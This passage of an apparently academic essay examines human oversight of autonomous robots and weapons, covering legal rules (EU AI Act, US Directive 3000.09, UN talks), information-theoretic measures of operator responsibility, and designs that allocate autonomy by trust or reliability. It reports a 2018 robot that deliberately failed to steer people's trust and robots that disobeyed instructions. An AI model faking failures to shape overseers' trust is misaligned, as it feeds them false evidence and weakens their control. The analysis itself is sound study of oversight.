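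The third property resembles the argument that authority should match responsibility, but adds that ability should match it too. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a car that can complete a whole trip unaided, but whose driver must supervise it constantly and take over on request. The manufacturer's advertising emphasises how much the car does by itself, and the car does not monitor the driver's attention. The driver has full authority, but if the advertising leads her to trust the car and stop watching the road, she may be unable to use that authority when she needs to take over. Greater trust would then be a reason to hold her less responsible, or to make the car check her attention, rather than to give it more control.

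Their other example is software that scores recorded job interviews from candidates' faces, voices and choice of words. The employer sets the passing score and thinks the system is cheap and less biased than people, but receives no explanation of the scores. The employer has authority over the system and comes close to endorsing it, yet could not tell a rejected candidate what she did wrong. None of the four properties, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues formulate them, requires the person in charge to trust the system or approve of what it does.

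In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (2020), the international law scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini start by distinguishing three roles that a human plays in the use of a weapon. These roles correspond closely to the three worries about autonomous weapons.

As a fail-safe actor, the human prevents a malfunction from leading to an attack on civilians or excessive harm to them. To do this, she needs time, information and a readiness to suspect that the machine is wrong. A trust-based rule removes her from this role when her trust is high, which is also when she is least likely to suspect a fault.

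As an accountability attractor, the human ensures that someone can be held legally responsible if the weapon's use breaks international law. To be responsible, she has to meet certain conditions, such as knowing what the weapon may do. If she signed off without that knowledge, she would be blamed unfairly.

Amoroso and Tamburrini's third role for the human, the moral agency enactor, is the closest to endorsement. In this role, the human ensures that a moral agent, not a machine, makes decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. But someone who thinks this matters wants a person to make the decision however much the operator trusts the machine. If a commander's confidence in a weapon were enough to let it choose whom to kill, the human would give up this role just when the weapon seemed most dependable. The role therefore supports human judgment about particular uses of force,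 and it counts against using trust to decide when that judgment is needed.

### What the European Union requires

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for selecting job applicants. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, decide not to use the system, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Another article requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

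Article 14 requires understanding and the power to intervene, and it leaves room for judgment about when to do so. It does not require trust, and overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much. A trust-based rule may be compatible with this requirement, but its designer would have to explain how overseers can resist automation bias when that bias gives the machine more control.

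Under the original Act, these duties would apply from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems, and from August 2027 to those built into products that other EU safety laws cover. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

### What the United States requires

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, January 2023), the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a human to approve each target. The directive covers weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention, so a commander may exercise judgment when deciding whether, where and for how long to use one.

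The directive also requires that operators have some understanding of the system and some power to intervene. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, give feedback on the state of the system, and include clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intend, it must stop or obtain further input from the operator. This last requirement is similar to the tracking condition, although it concerns only the intentions of the commander and operator, not all the moral reasons that might be relevant.

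The directive comes closest to addressing trust when it requires testing, training and tactics to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against a realistic enemy. This is the institution's confidence, based on tests before the weapon enters service, and it does not change with an operator's feelings during an attack. Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. These officials come closer to endorsing the weapon than the operator does, since they must consider how it should be used and sign the decision.

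In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, a deadline that passed in early September, and a review every year after that. The memorandum calls for AI systems that people can control, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A person could have this power to intervene even if she deeply distrusted the machine.

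Which systems the directive covers may matter more. In *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that officials still apply the definition of an autonomous weapon mainly to drones and munitions. They want it to include the software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many weapons at once. If that software chose the target, an operator who understood only the drone would not understand the decision she might have to answer for.

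### What the United Nations talks have produced

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 they endorsed a set of guiding principles. One principle is that humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons because accountability cannot be transferred to machines. The principles are not binding, and they do not specify what a commander must know or be able to do.

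Governments describe human control of weapons in different terms, but none of the following phrases requires the person in charge to trust the weapon. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, compares several versions. In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement. British military policy requires "appropriate human oversight", while NATO's principles refer to appropriate levels of judgment and care, with clear human responsibility. Oversight suggests watching the machine and being able to step in, whereas a person could exercise judgment before launching the weapon.

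Supporters of a treaty hoped that the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026 would agree to start negotiations, but opposition from the United States and Russia prevented this, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and refused at the end to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The conference works by consensus, so a single state could block an agreement.

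The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold points out that the instrument's content is unclear and its legal status unsettled, and that states could still delay adopting it as a binding protocol at a later meeting. For now, the decision gives commanders no new duty to understand an autonomous weapon, exercise judgment over its targets or keep the power to stop it.

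## How much of the outcome the operator determines

A commander may have the power to stop a weapon but rarely use it. If the weapon would have hit the same targets without him, his power made no difference to the outcome. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) use information theory to measure how much difference a person makes. They call this causal responsibility, meaning a person's actual contribution to the outcome, as opposed to the duties others have assigned to her.

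### Entropy and the operator's share

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. If there are two possible outcomes, with probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy in bits is

H = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If one outcome happens 90% of the time, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, because a guess will usually be right. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0.

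Let Z be the outcome, and let Y be everything that the machine measured, concluded and recommended. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains, on average, for someone who already knows Y. The operator's share is

share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

The share is 0 if the machine's part completely determines the outcome, since no uncertainty remains, and 1 if knowing the machine's part doesn't help predict the outcome.

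Suppose the inspection robot stops at each doorway and recommends going in or turning back, each equally often. The engineer makes the final decision, and she overrides 10% of the recommendations of each kind. Someone who hasn't seen the recommendation has only a 50% chance of predicting her decision, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Someone who has seen it can predict her decision with 90% confidence, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Her share is therefore 0.47.

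| How often she departs from the recommendation | Her share |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 1% of cases | 0.08 |
| 5% of cases | 0.29 |
| 10% of cases | 0.47 |
| 50% of cases | 1 |

Her share is 0.47 even though she changed 10% of the decisions, because even a few changes make her decisions much harder to predict.

An engineer who comes to trust the robot will usually follow it more often, so her share of the outcome will tend to fall as her trust grows. A trust-based rule then hands over control when she contributes least. A defender of the rule could welcome this, since an engineer who departs from the robot's advice in 1% of cases loses a share of only 0.08 when the robot takes over. But her small share also makes it harder to hold her responsible for a collision on the ground that she trusted the robot. If her trust led her to follow it almost every time, the robot largely determined what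 happened, and the people who built and chose it have more to explain than she does.

But the share depends on what the engineer does, so an engineer who always follows the robot without trusting it also has a share of 0.

### A weapon whose operator has the last word

Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a weapon system that detects objects and classifies each as a target or non-target. A human operator sees the classification and decides whether to attack. The operator also has some independent information. For example, the operator might see what the object looks like, while the machine relies on the object's electromagnetic signature. In the main example, one object in five is a target.

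The operator's share of the outcome depends mostly on how well the operator and the machine can each tell targets from other objects, which is called detection sensitivity. A detector that favours neither answer is right 69% of the time if its sensitivity is 1, and 87% if it is 2.3. The operator's share falls below 20% when the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, and is close to 0 when it is more than three times as high. If the two are equally sensitive, the operator's share is 40–60% when both are accurate and 60–80% when both are poor, because a poor machine gives the operator little information.

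These results are the same whether the operator must approve each attack or can only stop it, as long as there is enough time to decide. Either way, the operator has the final authority that the argument from responsibility demands, but may still determine almost none of the outcome. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

An operator who is poor at detecting targets can determine more of the outcome if she and the designers disagree about how bad different mistakes are. In one comparison, the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator. She determines less than 10% of the outcome when she and the machine require similar evidence before calling something a target, but 40–50% when their requirements differ by more than a factor of ten. An operator who is far more worried about killing civilians than the designers were will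 not attack just because the machine has reported a target. Her larger share then reflects her values rather than any greater skill at recognising targets.

The calculation assumes that conditions are stable and that the operator doesn't learn or tire. It also assumes that she is rational and knows exactly how often the machine makes each kind of mistake, so her trust is already accurate. Teaching operators to trust machines accurately would therefore not restore their influence where the machine is much better than they are, and it would reduce the influence of anyone who had trusted the machine too little.

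### What students did and what they felt

Real people are not perfectly calibrated, so Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the optimal shares with actual behaviour. Sixty students acted as factory inspectors. They had to reject rectangles of a taller, defective type, although the heights of the two types overlapped. A red or green light showed the verdict of an automated aid. The researchers varied the overlap to give half the students a sensitivity of 1 and the other half 2.3. Each student judged 100 items with a weak aid (sensitivity 1) and 100 with a strong one (sensitivity 2.3).

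| Students | Aid | Optimal share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The large gap is in the second row, where weak students with a strong aid contributed almost four times as much as they should have. This made their results worse. Together with the aid they reached a sensitivity of 2.0, and they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. Douer and Meyer attribute this to the students overestimating their own ability. In a second experiment, 30 weak students with the same strong aid had a measured share of 43%. When the designers' priorities differed from the students', so that the aid flagged 65% of the sound items as defective, the share rose to 85%, compared with an optimum of 73%.

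The students also rated how much they had relied on the aid and whether they could have done as well without it. Across the six conditions of the two experiments, the average felt contribution had a correlation of 0.94 with the measured contribution. But this shows only that students could tell in which conditions they had contributed more. On a scale from 1 to 7, the weak students rated their contribution with the strong aid at 2.5, which doesn't show whether they thought they were contributing 12% or 46%. A further analysis suggested that the ratings depended mostly on how good the students thought the aid was, and less on what they had contributed. An operator's answer could therefore mislead an employer who asked how much she had contributed to a result.

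### How observers judge the operator's part

People who watch an operator can also misjudge her share of the outcome. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020), 30 students did the inspection task while 30 others each watched one of them. All the inspectors were weak detectors. They again took too large a share, 49% with the strong aid and 81% with the weak one. Inspectors rated their own contribution at 4.5 with the weak aid and 2.5 with the strong one, whereas the observers' ratings fell only from 4.2 to 3.1. The observers noticed that the strong aid was better, but made less allowance for it than the inspectors did when judging the person's contribution. The inspectors were also biased, because they considered themselves better than the weak aid, which was exactly as good as they were.

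*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) looked for the same pattern in an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor reports that a milk tank is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes the tank with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors reports a full tank as empty, so roughly one alert in 4,000 is false. Operators estimate that, nine times out of ten, they can tell from memory whether a tank is empty.

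Suppose the operator gets an alert but remembers the tank as full. Alerts are so reliable that there is still a 99.8% chance that the tank is empty. Going to check costs 750 shekels in lost production if the tank is empty, so the expected cost is about 748 shekels. Flushing costs 5,040 shekels if the tank still contains milk, so the expected cost is about 11 shekels. The operator should flush the tank whatever he remembers, so his share is 0.

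The researchers then told five employees about an operator who had acted on a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among the five thought the man had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the quality manager and the chief financial officer held him fully responsible.

Douer and colleagues acknowledge that five answers from one factory are anecdotal, and the supervisor had a point. In the story, the supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier, and a tank normally lasts four hours, so the operator could have exposed the false alert by asking. The calculation covers alerts in general, so it leaves out the recent refill that made this one suspicious.

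Some evidence also suggests that people judge humans more harshly than machines for the same part in an event. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a human and an AI who stole money by hacking banks. When the researchers swapped the roles, participants judged the human to be more of a cause and more to blame than the AI had been in the same role.

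### Judging a single decision

The operator's average share of responsibility cannot show who caused a particular accident. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore proposes two measures for single events. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the operator, and the other estimates how reasonable the decision was given everything the operator knew.

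In their example, an alert makes it 72% likely that there is a real problem. The operator has seen strong evidence that there isn't, and the alert and her evidence together put the probability at 8%. She ignores the alert, but the problem turns out to be real. By the first measure, she had a large part in the bad outcome, because 79% of the information was hers. By the second, her decision was entirely reasonable.

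### Why a small share does not settle who should answer

An operator can have a large share in the outcome without exercising good judgment. Suppose one engineer departs from the robot's recommendation in 10% of cases because she has noticed something on the camera, and another does so whenever a ten-sided die lands on 1. Both have a share of 0.47. An engineer who ignores the robot and tosses a coin at every doorway has a share of 1, the highest possible. Douer and Meyer rule out such behaviour when they calculate optimal shares, because they assume a rational operator, but measured shares include every pointless departure, as they did for the weak students. Overrides help only when people have good reasons for them, so a designer who tried to maximise the operator's share could easily make the results worse.

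An engineer can also have a small share when she makes every decision herself. Suppose she and the robot each judge floors correctly 99% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and safe and unsafe floors are equally common. Even if she never looks at the robot's recommendations, they will agree in about 98% of cases. Anyone who knows the robot's recommendation can therefore nearly always predict her decision, and her share is 0.14. Douer and Meyer describe the measure as the person's unique contribution, and it leaves out whatever the machine would also have got right. An engineer with a small share may be obeying the robot blindly, or she may be checking every floor and agreeing with it. An engineer who checks would notice if the robot began to fail, and a trust-based rule that took her out of the decision would lose that protection.

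The measure would also make a poor standard of blame, because operators could lower their share by neglecting their work. If an engineer stops looking at the camera and accepts every recommendation, her share falls to 0, but she is still to blame if the robot hits a rescue worker who was plainly visible on her screen. Comparing her measured share with the optimal one would help. If a careful operator with the same camera would have had a share of 40%, her 0 suggests neglect, whereas the dairy operator's 0 was also his optimum. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) more directly compares what a person did with something else she could have done, taking into account the drawbacks of each way of deciding.

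Entropy captures only what varies, so it can assign no share of the outcome to someone who may still have to answer for it. If a manager decides in January how much rubble the robot may drive over, and nobody changes the setting all year, the setting adds no uncertainty to any particular run. The manager's share is therefore 0, although a different setting might have halved the collisions. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) makes a similar point about a torpedo, which only carries out a moral decision that people made before it left the ship. Under the tracing condition for meaningful human control, responsibility can go back to an earlier choice like this.

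An engineer who approves a trust-based rule before her shift is in the same position as the manager. Her share of the outcome is 0 in every run that the robot makes without a decision from her, but she may still have to answer for adopting the rule.

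## Rules that combine the operator's trust with the machine's reliability

An engineer who may have to answer for adopting a rule will want to know how many collisions to expect under it. That depends on how well she and the robot drive and on what she does when she disagrees with the rule. The calculations below use invented collision rates, so they show how to compare rules but not which one is best for a real robot.

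### When yielding to distrust pays

As before, the inspection robot collides in 2% of corridor runs when it drives itself and in 5% when its operator drives it. Suppose one switch disables the whole system, including the warnings that help the operator when she drives by hand. Without the warnings, she collides in 9% of runs.

The designer has to decide what the robot should do in corridors when its operator distrusts it there. If it yields, she drives, and the collision rate is 5%. If it insists on driving, some share q of distrustful operators disable the system and the others put up with it. The average collision rate is then

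2(1 − q) + 9q = 2 + 7q per cent

This is more than 5% if q is above 3/7, or about 43%. Yielding raises the rate by three percentage points for each operator who would have left the system on, and lowers it by four for each who would have disabled it.

Real machines could fall on either side of this threshold. The share of lane systems that American drivers had switched off was above it in 2016 and well below it in 2023, though those surveys covered all drivers, not only distrustful ones.

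Yielding also has to keep operators from disabling the system. If one distrustful operator in ten disables it even when it yields, the collision rate under yielding rises to 5.4%, and the break-even share rises to 49%.

A second switch that turned off the robot's driving but kept its warnings would change the result more. An operator who used it would collide in 5% of runs. If the designer insisted that the robot drive, the collision rate would then be 2 + 3q per cent, which is never above 5%, so the designer would have no reason to yield in advance. The robot could start out driving, and anyone who objected could take over without losing the warnings. This remedy for disuse does not require the software to estimate anyone's trust.

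*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) studies how to advise someone who will follow only part of the advice. In the model, a person follows the algorithm's recommendations with probability θ and otherwise does what she usually does. The algorithm looks for the advice that gives the best results for that value of θ. The paper shows that even rare departures can make the results far worse than either following the algorithm throughout or ignoring it. For example, a robot might plan a route through a narrow gap because it can steer through by itself. If the engineer takes over halfway, she faces a harder drive than on her usual route. If the robot's planner accounted for the takeover, it would choose a wider passage.

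### Why overtrust is different

On rubble, the robot collides in 12% of runs and the operator in 6%. Some operators trust the robot there and want it to drive. If the designer withholds control from the robot, some share r of them will force it to drive anyway, for example by marking the rubble as a corridor on its map. The robot then crosses the rubble at corridor speed and collides in 15% of runs. The average collision rate is

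6(1 − r) + 15r = 6 + 9r per cent

Letting the robot drive gives a rate of 12%, so withholding control is worse only if more than two-thirds of these operators would force the robot to drive.

With other invented numbers, the two thresholds could be closer together or even switch order, but the difference between yielding to distrust and yielding to overtrust does not depend only on the numbers. Yielding to an operator who undertrusts a robot that drives better than she does leaves her with her own collision rate, as if the robot could not drive itself, whereas yielding to her when she overtrusts a robot that drives worse than she does raises the collision rate above her own.

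Operators can also reduce automation more easily than they can increase it. An operator who wants less automation may only need to flip a switch, and a designer who removes the switch also prevents her from stopping a faulty robot. If she wants more automation than the designer allows, she has to make the robot do something it is built to refuse. Drivers do find ways around attention checks, but a designer can make this harder without removing a control that people need for safety. The argument from disuse therefore supports lowering a machine's autonomy when the operator distrusts it far better than it supports raising autonomy when she trusts it too much.

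This conclusion assumes that the designer knows the collision rates, that all collisions are equally serious, and that an operator who has to drive against her wishes drives as well as usual. If she is also looking after two other robots, she might collide in 14% of rubble runs. In that case the robot should drive, whether or not she trusts it.

*Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) proposes that the robot should dampen the operator's trust when she trusts it too much. A designer can identify overtrust only by knowing the machine's reliability, and a designer who knows the reliability can use it directly to decide who should drive. The operator's trust then matters only for predicting how she will react.

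### A robot that asks for help

In *When To Seek Help*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) tested a rule that yields to distrust. Participants supervised a simulated robot arm that collected objects from grocery shelves. It succeeded in 97% of attempts at easy objects and 75% of attempts at hard ones, which had an obstacle in the way. For each object, the robot could try by itself or ask the supervisor to collect it with a joystick. The supervisor could also interrupt an attempt. The team gained three points if the robot succeeded, one if it asked for help and none if the supervisor interrupted. It lost four points if the robot failed.

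The researchers used the behaviour of 33 people to fit a model in which trust is either high or low. With hard objects, supervisors let the robot finish 94% of its attempts when their trust was high, but only 43% when it was low. A finished attempt at a hard object is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average, so trying is worth about 1.18 points under high trust and 0.54 under low trust. Asking for help is worth 1 point, so the robot should try hard objects only when trust is high. With easy objects, even distrustful supervisors let the robot finish 97% of the time, so the robot should always try.

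Under the resulting rule, the robot asked for help with a hard object unless it estimated at least a 73% chance that the supervisor's trust was high. In a second experiment, the researchers compared this robot with one that never asked for help, and analysed the results of 18 people who worked with both. The median score was 84 with the robot that followed the rule and 69 with the other. Participants also reported more trust in the robot that followed the rule.

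This is good evidence that an estimate of trust can improve a team's results, at least when the rule also takes account of how hard the task is. But the scoring was unusually favourable to such a rule. By the researchers' estimates, a robot that ignored trust would average 1.02 points per hard object if it always tried and 1 if it always asked for help. With averages this close, even a little information about the supervisor could change which option was better. Mangalindan and colleagues also did not test a robot that always asked for help with hard objects, so part of the gain could have come from asking more often. Because supervisors could interrupt only single attempts, the experiment does not show whether yielding stops people from disabling a system altogether.

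### How yielding affects trust over time

A rule that hands control to the operator when she distrusts the robot can also prolong her distrust, because she never sees the robot succeed. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a decision maker finds out how well a machine performs only when she decides to act. A doctor who decides against a biopsy, for example, does not learn what it would have shown. Even a rational decision maker may therefore never discover how accurate the machine is, and may keep overruling it indefinitely.

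Letting a good robot do more might raise trust in it. In *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust*, Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024) had 24 people steer a robot arm in another room to follow a moving target while they tapped a rhythm. Software blended each person's commands with the robot's. The analysis compared a low-autonomy setting, which gave the robot's commands a weight of 20%, with a high-autonomy setting, which gave them 80%.

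Participants trusted the robot more under high autonomy, although they had less control. Their average tracking error also fell from 2.2 to 0.8 centimetres, and smaller errors were associated with higher trust. They found the work less demanding, but neither their tapping nor their pupils showed a clear difference in mental effort.

The robot's own tracking was highly accurate, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that participants may simply have been more comfortable with better performance. They did not test an imperfect robot, and giving more control to one that often hits rubble could easily reduce trust. Participants also could not refuse the high setting, so the study cannot show how many distrustful operators would have switched it off. But the results do suggest that a reliable robot that does less when trust is low may help keep trust low.

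A short trial could give the operator some experience of the robot without forcing it on her permanently. Suppose she has 1,000 corridor runs ahead of her and can expect 50 collisions if the robot always yields. Suppose instead that the robot drives the first 50 runs, and that one distrustful operator in ten responds by disabling the system at once and has 90 collisions. An operator whom the trial persuades lets the robot drive all 1,000 runs and has 20. One who remains unpersuaded drives the other 950 runs herself and has 48.5 in total. On average, the trial reduces collisions if it persuades more than about 9% of distrustful operators.

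Williams and colleagues classed about a third of the participants they modelled as having pessimistic trust dynamics and 8% as having optimistic ones. One early collision might undo much of what a trial had achieved with a pessimistic operator. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) concludes that people are only partly rational in how they adjust their trust after working with automation.

The task chosen for the trial may also matter. In the model by Mangalindan and colleagues, success with a hard object restored lost trust 64% of the time, whereas success with an easy one never did. Their estimates for distrustful supervisors are quite uncertain, but they suggest that a faultless run on an easy task, such as driving down an empty corridor, might not restore trust. The robot in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), by contrast, built trust by handling low-risk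 objects first. It also sometimes failed deliberately, in order to adjust people's trust and improve the team's performance. Deliberate failures may be useful, but an operator who doesn't know about them forms her opinion of the robot from false evidence, which makes her trust an even poorer substitute for her judgment.

A distrusted robot can also explain itself instead of yielding. In *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling*, Li and Zhang (2023) point out that merely matching a robot's autonomy to trust can waste its abilities. They had 16 students play a simulated earthquake rescue in which only the robots could detect a gas leak. In one condition, how readily the robots departed from instructions was fixed by the level of trust the student had reported earlier. In the other, the robots estimated trust as they worked and tried to repair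 it, for example by explaining why they had disobeyed.

Teams with the second kind of robot avoided an explosion almost every time, significantly more often than teams with the first kind, and all 16 students preferred it. The two kinds differed both in whether their autonomy adapted and in whether they tried to repair trust, so the study cannot separate the two effects. Two students still wanted a way to override the robots.

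### Four designs compared

The table shows the results of four designs for the extreme operator from the first example, who distrusts the robot in corridors and trusts it on rubble. It assumes that she makes as many corridor runs as rubble runs and does not disable the system.

| Design | Corridors | Rubble | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust alone decides | She drives: 5% | The robot drives: 12% | 8.5% |
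| Reliability sets a ceiling on autonomy, and she may take less | She chooses to drive: 5% | She has to drive: 6% | 5.5% |
| Autonomy levels agreed before the mission | The robot drives: 2% | She drives: 6% | 4% |
| She may override in either direction but has to record a reason | She overrides and drives: 5% | She overrides and lets the robot drive: 12% | 8.5% at first |

Sharing control according to trust alone works badly because it doesn't protect against a machine that is trusted but unreliable. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) reports that the unreliable robot completed only 33% of its tasks but ended with the highest average trust of any scenario. The people were simulated too, so this result shows only what can follow from the model's assumptions. If the same happened in a real team, a rule based on trust alone would give the unreliable robot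 the most control.

A reliability ceiling prevents this while leaving the operator free to do more of the work herself. It also lets her take over when she sees rubble that is missing from the robot's map. Its main weakness is that it requires knowing how reliable the robot is in each kind of place. If the robot collides once in 50 runs, the observed rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 10%. A designer with so little evidence should set a low ceiling at first.

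Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, propose a way to raise such a ceiling gradually. Their system has four levels of autonomy:

- a person does the task
- the machine asks for approval before it acts
- the machine acts while a person watches and can intervene
- the machine acts without supervision

Limits set in advance determine which levels the machine may use in each situation, and the machine needs a person's permission to try a level beyond them. It learns from approvals, refusals and overrides which level has the lowest total penalty, including the penalty for human help. In one simulation, after about 150 trips and 275 pieces of feedback, a delivery robot had reached the best level in nearly all the situations it still encountered.

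But this method can perpetuate undertrust. The authors acknowledge that such a system is "only as competent as the human authority believes it to be". If a person always refuses the robot permission to drive in corridors, it will never drive there, even if it could do so well.

Levels agreed before the mission give the best result in the table because the operator lets the robot drive in corridors. She might accept this if she has had time to study the robot's record, much as fighter pilots can accept an automatic recovery before they fly. If she disables the system in corridors instead, her collision rate there rises to 9% and her overall rate to 7.5%, which is worse than under the ceiling. An agreed plan also cannot cover everything she might find in the building.

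Recording the reasons for overrides helps others correct both the robot and the operator, although it doesn't prevent any collisions at first. Basich and colleagues give the example of a robot that can push doors open but cannot pull them. If the robot can't tell push doors from pull doors, a person who correctly approves only push doors will seem to be answering at random, and the robot may end up doing very little. If the person adds "this door opens towards you", an engineer can see what the robot needs to learn.

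The team could combine these designs without software that estimates the operator's trust. They could agree on autonomy levels before the mission and use the robot's record to set the ceiling. The operator could then take more control at any time, but to exceed the ceiling she would have to record a reason and perhaps get a colleague's approval.

### Webb and Hunt's proposal

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, want robots to estimate trust as part of a broader plan for teams that work in dangerous places. They aim for "satisficing" trust, which *Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust* (2023) describes as the minimum a team needs to make progress with its mission. This minimum varies with the situation. A firefighter may trust a robot enough to let it map an empty building but not enough to let it move among injured people.

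Before a mission, team members report how much they trust the robots and learn how the robots make decisions and where they may fail. The team also agrees on a concept of operations, a plan that sets out the levels of autonomy, what triggers a switch between them, and who is responsible for what. The plan might allow full autonomy for a slow robot in an empty building but require more human control of an unreliable drone near civilians.

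During the mission, each robot estimates how much its teammates trust it and how much it can trust them. It can base these estimates on people's interventions, movements and physiological signals, and on how the team communicates. If people's trust is too low for the task, the robot can try to raise it, for example by explaining a decision or apologising for a mistake. Alternatively, the team can reduce the trust the task requires by giving the robot less autonomy and a person more control. If people trust the robot more than its abilities justify, it can warn them about its limits.

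Webb and Hunt would leave value judgments to people. If a robot is watching a building and a civilian nearby needs help to escape, they think the robot should ideally pass the decision to a human teammate, because they doubt that designers can build the right values into it beforehand. They also expect some situations to require more trust than a robot could or should obtain. In those situations, a person has to take more control even if the team thinks highly of the robot.

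After the mission, the team compares what happened with the plan. It uses logs to check the estimates of trust and runs simulations to see whether other responses would have worked better.

This proposal avoids the worst feature of allocation by trust alone, since it treats overtrust as a problem to correct rather than a reason to give the robot more control. But its drone example is an easy case, because the drone is unreliable and a rule based on reliability would also lower its autonomy. A reliable drone that people distrust is a harder case, and Webb and Hunt do not give a rule for choosing between winning people's trust and yielding to their distrust. The break-even calculation could help, because it shows that the choice depends on how many people would otherwise stop using the drone and what they would lose.

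*Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (Baber, Waterson and colleagues, 2024) describes a related idea. If the teammate best suited to a job has little trust from the others, the team may give the job to the next most suitable one, provided that this teammate is also likely to stay within moral, ethical and legal limits. Yielding to distrust then reduces performance only by the difference between the best and the second-best performer. Baber and colleagues illustrated the idea with four software agents in a simulated maze, so they did not test whether people would accept this arrangement.

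The evidence for the larger proposal is also limited. In a study by Webb and Hunt, 22 participants each worked with two robots in a space of about 200 square metres, while the researchers deliberately interrupted communications. Changes in participants' trust correlated with how closely their movements matched those of the robot they used most. This suggests that movement could help a robot estimate trust, but not that the team does better if the robot responds to the estimate.

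Designers of robots with variable autonomy also lacked suitable ways to measure whether people remain in control, so Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, asked a focus group of five experts how to measure this. Webb and Hunt describe no trial of their whole system, so it is unclear whether estimating trust during a mission would work better than a plan the team agreed beforehand.
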